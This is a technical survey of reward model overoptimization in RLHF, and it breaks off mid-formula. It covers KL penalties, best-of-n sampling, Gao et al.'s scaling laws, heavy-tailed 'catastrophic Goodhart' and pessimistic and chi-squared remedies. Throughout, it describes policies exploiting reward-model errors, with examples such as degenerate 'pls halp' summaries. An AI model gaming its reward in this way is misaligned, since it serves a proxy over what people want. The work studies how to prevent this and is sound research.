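# Methods for mitigating overoptimization of learned reward models

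## How a policy comes to exploit a learned reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which response they will choose, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is wrong in places, training against it for long enough raises its score without improving the responses, and past some point their quality often falls. This is called overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimization is easy to miss during training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which the reward curve keeps climbing while separate evaluations peak and then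 decline.

### From preference pairs to a policy

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT with the version of RLHF that matters most here, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The result is a policy, a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. A frozen copy serves as the reference policy π₀ for measuring how far later training moves the model.

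Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Every ranking yields a set of pairs (nine responses give 36), and on those pairs the group trained the reward model, a language model whose last layer puts out a single number r(x, y) instead of a distribution over words. The Bradley-Terry model links the numbers to the choices. It assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

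P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A reward difference r(x, a) − r(x, b) of 1 means that people choose response a over response b 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means that they choose it 88% of the time. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) over all labeled pairs, where a is the response the labelers chose in each pair.

This loss doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, because adding a constant to all of them leaves their differences unchanged. The loss is computed only on responses in the comparison data, so r(x, y) is an extrapolation for any response unlike those. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

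In the last step the policy trains by reinforcement learning, here with an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO), on prompts that carry no human labels at all. It maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the responses y come from π and the second term charges the policy for moving away from the reference, at a price β. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had earlier given two reasons for such a charge. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained.

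### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The distance in that formula is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))], with y drawn from π

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates its size with a policy that draws repeatedly from π₀ until a response lands in some chosen subset. This policy's KL divergence from π₀ is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability, so restricting a model to its top 1% of responses gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

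One can also optimize against a reward model with no further training of the policy. Best-of-n sampling means drawing n responses from π₀ and keeping the one with the highest score. This too amounts to a new policy, because the winner of n draws follows a different distribution from a single draw, and its distance from π₀ is easy to work out. Let u be the share of π₀'s probability that lies on responses scoring no higher than a given one. For a single draw u is uniform between 0 and 1; for the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n there, the result is

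KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 256, the KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the original policy is 5.545 − 0.996, or about 4.5 nats, roughly the same as from keeping only the top 1% of samples. The divergence grows only logarithmically with n, so reaching 10 nats takes an n of about 60,000. This is why OpenAI regards best-of-n as suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

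Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula as an exact value, and later papers repeated it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. The derivation above treats u as continuous, which fails when single responses have sizeable probability. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good one every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 256, the error is negligible for paragraphs of text, each of which has a tiny probability, but it may not be for one-word answers.

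### Selection for upward errors

A reward model's score for a response can be written as X + Z, where X is the true quality and Z is the error. The errors may well average to zero over everything π₀ produces, but they will be positive on average among the highest-scoring responses, because selecting for a high score favors both high quality and positive error. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates are, on average, less able than their height would suggest.

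Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out its size in the simplest case. Let X and Z be independent and normal, both with mean zero. Then X and X + Z are jointly normal, and the expected quality at a given score c lies on a straight line through the origin with slope Cov(X, X + Z)/Var(X + Z). Independence reduces the covariance to Var(X), so that

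E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The remaining share, Var(Z)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), is error. If the variance of the errors is a third of the variance of quality, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.5 and an expected error of 0.5. Gao and colleagues proved that nearly the same split holds when the errors are small and bounded, whatever their distribution.

This mechanism causes only disappointment. The slope is positive and does not depend on c, so a higher score always means higher expected quality, even if only a small part of each gain is real. *Embedded Agency* therefore advises "just use Bayes!" for this kind of Goodhart effect. Discounting every score by the same factor corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so the same policy maximizes both the original and the discounted score.

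The reassurance depends on thin tails, however. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same sum of goal and independent error under several distributions. With normal errors, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. When quality is bounded and the errors are exponential, expected quality reaches a plateau. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, score and quality become negatively correlated at the top, so a very high score is better evidence of a large error than of an excellent response. Under the paper's rule of thumb for heavy tails, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can do harm even when the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.99.

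### Leaving the data behind

So far we have assumed that the errors are independent of quality and have one fixed distribution. These assumptions do not hold for a language model, because optimization moves the policy towards responses that are rare or absent in the comparison data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimization as pushing the policy into low-density regions, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may score every longer answer higher, including answers far longer than any it was fitted on. This effect is called extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* compares it to extrapolation, and regressional Goodhart to interpolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because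 the relation between score and quality changes abruptly outside the familiar range.

Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization in policies trained to summarize Reddit posts. They trained the policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices. The summaries from a heavily optimized policy, at a KL of 250 nats, still convey the rough gist of each post, but they share a bizarre template in which somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, followed by three question marks and a clause on what this is "negatively effecting". Many end in "pls halp".

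Those endings may come from a bias in the reward model. In a separate test, the group took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and appended "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary above the original about two-thirds of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so about a quarter of the time. The policy that wrote those endings was trained against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter model, so the result only suggests a connection. A small bias like this would hardly matter in ranking ordinary summaries, but an optimizer could magnify it until the policy used such endings routinely.

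### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Human labels are too expensive for plotting such curves in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the gold reward along the way. They set the KL penalty to zero for almost all of the PPO runs, having found that it acted much like early stopping.

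In every case the gold reward rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple laws fit the gold reward R as a function of the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, with R set to zero at the starting policy. The α and β in these laws are constants fitted to each curve, and this β is not the penalty coefficient above. Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
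|---|---|---|
| Gold reward R | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score under best-of-n, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) On these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses it at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, so its decline is more gradual. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose it because the alternatives they tried either fit and extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. The best-of-n formula is better supported.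 They settled on it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results when they later extended the runs to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

They attribute most of the fall, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart would appear in α, as the amount by which the gold reward's initial slope falls short of the proxy score's slope. This interpretation is plausible given the algebra above, but the experiment did not separate the two causes. The group also found no law that fit the proxy scores well.

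Reward model size had the clearest effect. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and β fell as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit all sizes and only β varied. Because the peak there depends exponentially on α/β, a modest reduction in β shifts the peak substantially.

More comparison data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 raised it substantially, so the number of distinct comparisons mattered more than the number of passes. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since tried to fill this gap in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward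 optimization*.

Surprisingly, a larger policy did not appear to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

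In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to degrade it. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak. A policy can drift in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal while adding little divergence. The number of nats that is safe for one method is therefore no guide to what is safe for another.

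The gold reward is itself only a model. One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored higher but the gold model scored much lower, at −0.34. This is an example of overoptimization. At n = 30,000, however, the proxy chose an answer about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the riddle's usual answer, a sponge. Single questions are noisy, and the curves average over many of them, but the example shows that the experiment doesn't measure any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and add that errors common to both reward models might keep the results from carrying over to human labels.

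### Where one can intervene

Limiting the policy's movement, through a KL penalty, early stopping or a modest n, sets the value of d but does not change the curves. Other methods aim to change the curves. Some alter the reward signal before it reaches the policy, for instance by capping it or by lowering the reward for responses on which the reward model is uncertain. Others build a reward model with fewer errors, or with errors that are harder for the policy to reach. Others collect comparisons on the current policy's responses, so that the reward model extrapolates less.

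## Penalizing distance from a reference policy, and when that fails

Adding the penalty β · KL(π ‖ π₀) to the objective changes the best policy from one that always gives the highest-scoring response to a reweighted version of the reference policy. A short derivation gives its exact form.

### The policy at the optimum

For a prompt x, let

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / C(x)

where C(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over responses from π₀, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

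r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log C(x)

Put this expression in place of the reward in the objective, and the π₀ terms cancel:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log C(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum.

Under π*, the odds of response a against response b are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β). With β = 1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is 22,000, and with β = 0.02 it is about 5 × 10²¹. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β that suits one reward model may therefore be wrong for another.

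Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Without the penalty, they point out, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward model is perfect. They call this distribution collapse. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps much of the reference policy's fluency and variety. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, relied on the penalty to keep story continuations coherent and on topic, and asked labelers to judge only whether a continuation was cheerful, or vividly descriptive.

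The Bayesian reading also separates two failures: π* may be a bad target, or training may not reach it. Overoptimization is mainly the first. With the score split into quality X and error Z as before, π* multiplies each response's probability by exp(X/β) · exp(Z/β), so an overestimate of 1 raises a response's probability as much as a real improvement of 1. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly points out that a smaller KL budget still leaves the policy maximizing the same faulty proxy.

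If the scores of π₀'s responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then π* raises their mean by σ²/β and has a KL divergence from π₀ of σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain in proxy reward is σ√(2 · KL). Earlier work observed that reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout RLHF training, and Korbak and colleagues list this observation as unexplained. The normal case gives this relation for the optimal policies at different values of β, but a training run need not pass through those policies.

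### Computing the penalty and choosing β

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute, so training code estimates it from the responses that the policy samples. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), and the penalty splits up in the same way. The charge for token t is

β · [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π₀(y_t | x, y_<t)]

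where y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Usually, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the policy incurs these charges token by token and receives the reward model's score at the end of the response. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.1, the difference is log 5, or 1.61 nats, and with β = 0.02 the charge is 0.032. A token that the policy makes less likely than the reference did earns a small bonus. Only the average over many samples is sure not to be negative.

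Many implementations use a less noisy estimate. Let ρ be the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The plain estimate is −log ρ, and the alternative is ρ − 1 − log ρ, which is never negative and has the same average, because ρ averages 1 over the policy's own samples. Estimates with the same average can still push the policy in different directions, depending on whether the code subtracts them from the reward, as above, or adds them to the loss that the software differentiates. Tang and Munos (2025) showed in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that adding them to the loss generally gives the wrong gradient, and they found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers. With the plain estimate, the resulting gradient averages exactly zero, so the penalty only adds noise.

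Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried all four combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators*, training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Training was stable with the plain estimate in the reward, the only combination with a correct gradient. Putting the plain estimate in the loss made several runs unstable. Putting the alternative estimate in the reward led to partial or complete collapse. Putting it in the loss, as the popular algorithm GRPO does, kept training stable, but the gradient is then that of a different divergence, with π and π₀ swapped at each token. At β = 0.05, the correct version beat the GRPO version by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for one model, and by 16% and 4% for the other. These runs used an automatic answer check as the reward, so they are evidence about how to implement the penalty, not about its effect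 on overoptimization. They do give some reason to doubt any report that the penalty made no difference if the code put the plain estimate in the loss.

Theory gives little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues concede, and developers tune it by trial and error. For InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports poor human ratings at β = 0 and β = 2, and the best ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02.

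A fixed β doesn't fix the distance, however. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β follow it:

e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" adjusts the KL penalty coefficient β during training to keep the policy's KL divergence from the reference near a target. β rises when the divergence is above the target and falls when it is below. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The target was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing.

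This controller can overshoot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive β in which the policy drifted far from its starting point, the penalty grew until it outweighed the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training. Without a penalty, PPO reached a higher proxy reward but diverged much further. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book's course that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, or to no penalty in many recipes with automatically checkable rewards.

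### What the penalty changes in practice

Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in the gold-reward experiment described earlier, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. When they plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the reference policy, the curves for different penalties coincided. A run with a stronger penalty stopped at a smaller divergence, but stopping an unpenalized run at that divergence would have given the same gold reward.

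The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the reference policy. This is roughly what one would expect, since penalizing distance favors changes that gain the most proxy reward per nat. Gold reward at a given distance did not increase, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened.

Gao and colleagues cautioned that they had seen some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO itself also discourages large steps away from a recent version of the policy. This indirectly slows the drift from the starting point, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though they did not know why.

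Other experiments look more favorable to the penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained against an ordinary reward model did much better with KL regularization than without it, and the InstructGPT ratings also favor the penalty. These results need not conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal distances from the reference policy. The other experiments compared policies at the end of training, when an unpenalized policy may have gone well past its peak. A penalty that acts like early stopping is still useful to someone who would otherwise train for too long.

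Penalizing distance from the reference can impede learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) swept β for a one-billion-parameter policy trained to summarize Reddit posts. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but also reduced its exploration. The paper's own method, which suppresses only updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate distance from the reference. As the paper notes, the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Raising β also lowered accuracy in Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs. At the extreme, *ARMOR* (2026) found that β = 1 penalized every deviation uniformly and training stagnated. The trade-off extends to image generators. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that a weaker initial penalty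 sped up optimization, while a stronger one usually produced better-looking images.

Training probably doesn't reach π* either. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model with a known reward by sampling many continuations from π₀ and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, PPO still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, although longer training closed most of the gap. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the reward partway through training. They found that the policy's first response did not depend on β, and that its eventual response leveled off short of the KL optimum, as if β were larger by about 0.003 to 0.007.

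### Unlimited reward at almost no distance

The argument for the penalty is that a policy close to the reference cannot exploit the reward model much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is false when the reward has heavy tails.

Take the rewards of responses drawn from π₀, and let P(r > s) be the chance that a reward exceeds s. The distribution is heavy-tailed if

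e^(ts) · P(r > s) → ∞ as s → ∞, for every t > 0

A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions aren't. In their first theorem, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M, however high, and any budget ε, however small, some policy has a mean reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy π₀ below ε. They then extend this result to language models.

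The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold s to c/s, for some constant c, without changing the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold. The added probability goes to responses with rewards above s, so the mean reward rises by at least about c/s · s = c. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/s) · (−log P(r > s)). For a heavy-tailed distribution, −log P(r > s) grows more slowly than s, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, while the increase in mean reward stays at about c or more. Since c can be any number, the mean reward has no upper limit.

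Suppose that P(r > s) = s⁻² for all s above 1. Responses scoring over 10,000 then have a probability of 10⁻⁸ under π₀. A policy that raises this to 0.001 gains at least about 10 in mean reward. (The gain is nearer 20, because rewards beyond a threshold average twice the threshold in this distribution.) The KL divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats

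If the threshold is instead 1,000,000, where π₀ has a probability of 10⁻¹², raising that probability to 0.00001 gives the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the two divergences would allow gains of at most 0.14 and 0.02.

Changing β does not fix this, because heavy tails make C(x), the average of exp(r/β) under π₀, infinite for every β. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum, and the formula for π* does not define a policy.

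The effect on quality depends on whether quality itself is light-tailed or heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that the mean of a light-tailed quantity can barely change when the KL divergence is tiny. If quality is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore have arbitrarily high proxy reward but almost exactly the same quality as the reference policy, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. In the example, 999 responses in 1,000 follow the original distribution and the other one exploits an enormous error, so the optimization neither improves average quality nor reduces it much.

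The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, which could allow quality to grow too. They are more worried about a cap on the KL divergence, or a controller that steers it towards a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' did. They argue informally, from a toy model, that when the allowed divergence is fixed and the exploited errors are already very large, a policy can gain more by making those errors larger still than by maintaining the quality of its other responses. A bounded reward would rule out the problem, and so would some stricter measures of distance. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves this for one such measure, the Rényi divergence, under a broad class of tails.

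### Light tails, and errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors instead have light tails and are independent of quality, expected quality at the KL optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero, as long as quality has no upper bound. The weight in the formula for π* splits into exp(X/β) and exp(Z/β), and when X and Z are independent under π₀, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of X. At a given β, the optimal policy therefore has exactly the quality it would have with a perfect reward model, and the errors only increase the KL divergence and inflate the score.

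Strictly, the result requires tails thinner than any exponential. If the chance of an error above z falls as e^(−z), the average of exp(Z/β) is infinite for every β up to 1, and there is again no optimum.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails of the reward distributions for two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by the chat model Llama 7B. The Pythia rewards looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on Llama's text. On random tokens, Starling's rewards were heavier-tailed than a normal distribution. One outlier there might indicate a heavy tail, but the other diagnostics were consistent with a light one. Because Llama is a far more realistic reference policy than a generator of random tokens, they concluded that Starling's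 rewards were probably light-tailed.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method developed for attacking language models. The best sequence they found scored only about 2.2, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward and diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats. Drawing about 1.7 million ordinary samples and keeping the best would result in the same divergence.

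This result is reassuring about the two reward models tested, but it is weak evidence about others. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and reinforcement learning may be a stronger optimizer that could find high rewards the search missed. Light-tailed rewards also don't strictly imply light-tailed errors, although heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed rewards only if quality cancelled out the large errors.

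The assumption that errors are independent of quality is the bigger difficulty. Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are dependent, so a policy pushed towards large errors may pick up features that people dislike. Such dependence would be an instance of extremal Goodhart. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors.

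Even mild-looking dependence is enough to break the guarantee. In one of their examples quality is standard normal, and the error has mean zero at every level of quality. The error is normal with variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nothing here is heavy-tailed or biased. But under strict selection for a high score, nearly every winner comes from the middle range, where the errors are, and expected quality never gets past about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favors the upper end of that range, so it is 1.)

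A penalty on distance cannot correct for this, because it contains no information about which high-scoring responses are bad. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) made this point precisely in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for rewards from an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Suppose the check accepts some wrong answers. If the labels on the accepted answers were swapped, so that the right ones became wrong and the wrong ones right, every reward and gradient in training would stay the same. An update that makes wrong answers rarer under the original labels would therefore make right answers rarer under the swapped ones. So no rule based only on the policy and the check's verdicts, including any KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers. To get such a guarantee, Moya and colleagues had to add outside judgments of whether some of the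 accepted answers were correct.

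## Pessimism, coverage and stricter measures of distance

Pessimism is the principle that a policy should avoid responses whose quality can't be determined from the data. A policy that follows it can avoid many of a reward model's errors, even if nobody knows which responses are overrated. The principle comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning policies from a fixed dataset. Applying it requires a measure of how well the data represent the responses a policy would give, and the KL divergence is a poor one.

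### Coverage

Suppose the comparison data consist of responses drawn from π₀. Let w be the ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x). The coverage coefficient of a policy, also called its concentrability coefficient, is the average of this ratio over the policy's own responses:

W(π) = E[w], with y drawn from π

W equals 1 when π is π₀, and larger values mean worse coverage. If a policy always gives the same response, and that response has probability p under π₀, then W is 1/p but the KL divergence from π₀ is only log(1/p). For a one-in-10,000 response, W is 10,000 and the KL divergence is 9.2 nats.

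W limits how much the reward model's errors can grow as the policy moves. Let e be the error on a response, measured against a common baseline because comparisons reveal only differences, and let ε be its root-mean-square size under π₀. Since the average of w² under π₀ is W(π), the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|e|] = E_π₀[w · |e|] ≤ √W(π) · ε

If ε is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.2 for a policy with W = 4, but it could be as large as 10 for a policy with W = 10,000. No such inequality holds with the KL divergence in place of W.

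Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this coefficient to distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under single-policy concentrability, the number of comparisons needed to match a good policy π* grows with W(π*) alone. Under all-policy concentrability, it grows with the largest W of any policy training could produce, so one badly covered policy is enough to make that number large.

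An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. For some prompt, π₀ gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, A and B, have probability 0.005 each. A is worth 1, and B and all the remaining responses are worth 0. A developer compares 100 pairs of responses and chooses between two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the values of A and B. About 13% of the time, neither A nor B appears among the 200 responses. Both candidates then fit the data equally well, and the developer may choose the wrong one.

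With β = 0.1, the KL-optimal policy for the wrong reward function gives B 60% of the time. Its true expected reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255. The developer could not have learned from the data that A was excellent, because always answering A has a coverage coefficient of 200. But always giving the decent response has a coefficient of only 2, so there was enough data to choose it.

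### Scoring by the worst plausible reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out a pessimistic estimate for rewards that are linear in known features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). This is the situation of someone who trains only the last layer of a network. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a reward model, gives an estimate θ̂. Their method keeps every θ that the data don't rule out, which is an ellipsoid around θ̂, and values each policy by the worst θ in it:

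pessimistic value = estimated value − f · √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u)

Here u is the policy's average feature vector minus a baseline's, and Σ is the average outer product of the feature differences in the compared pairs, plus a small term that makes it invertible. The radius f shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons. The deduction is small in directions covered by many comparisons and large elsewhere. In the simplest case, where each response has a separate reward, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes the deduction as inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons.

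Zhu and colleagues prove that the plain estimate can fail however much data there is. In their example, four responses have features (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the true θ is (−1, 0.1), so their rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. (The paper includes a third coordinate, which is zero for every response.) All but one of the n comparisons are between the first two responses, and the last is between the second and the third. That single comparison is the only evidence about θ's first coordinate, and it comes out the wrong way 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted first coordinate is positive, the first two responses outrank the others, and the policy's reward is at least 1 below that of the best response. More comparisons of the first two responses don't help, because they give information only about the second coordinate.

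The pessimistic estimate avoids this problem. With high probability the ellipsoid contains the true θ, so the worst-case value of each of the first two responses can't exceed its true reward, which is −0.9 or −1. The deduction for the fourth response depends on the well-measured coordinate and shrinks as 1/√n, so with enough data the method picks the right response.

The general proof has the same shape. When the ellipsoid contains the truth, no policy's pessimistic value is above its true value. The chosen policy π̂ has the highest pessimistic value, so

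true value of π̂ ≥ pessimistic value of π̂ ≥ pessimistic value of π* ≥ true value of π* − 2 · (deduction for π*)

The bound includes only the penalty for π*, so the data need to cover only that policy well, a condition called single-policy concentrability. Without pessimism, one would also have to bound the error at whatever policy the optimizer found.

Zhu and colleagues concede that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly for a neural network. Their extension to nonlinear rewards includes an error term that doesn't vanish as n grows, and *Iterative Data Smoothing* notes that a neural network's rewards may be unbounded, whereas the theory assumes they are bounded. Practical versions replace the ellipsoid with something easier to compute, such as the lowest score from several reward models or a penalty on the policy.

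### The chi-squared penalty

If W(π) governs how far errors can grow, one can penalize it directly with the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀, which equals W(π) − 1. This penalizes each response in proportion to its ratio w, while the KL divergence penalizes it in proportion to log w. For a response that the policy has made 22,000 times as likely, the chi-squared penalty is about 22,000 and the KL penalty is about 10.

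Using the chi-squared divergence also closes most of the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found. In the heavy-tailed example above, moving the exploit further out shrinks the KL divergence toward zero, but the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the mean reward by at most the reward's standard deviation under π₀ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. A policy can therefore gain unlimited reward at almost no chi-squared divergence only if the reward has infinite variance under π₀.

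Huang and colleagues put the penalty into an algorithm called χ²-preference optimization, or χPO. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs and lets β log w play the part of the reward. χPO replaces that expression with

β · (w + log w)

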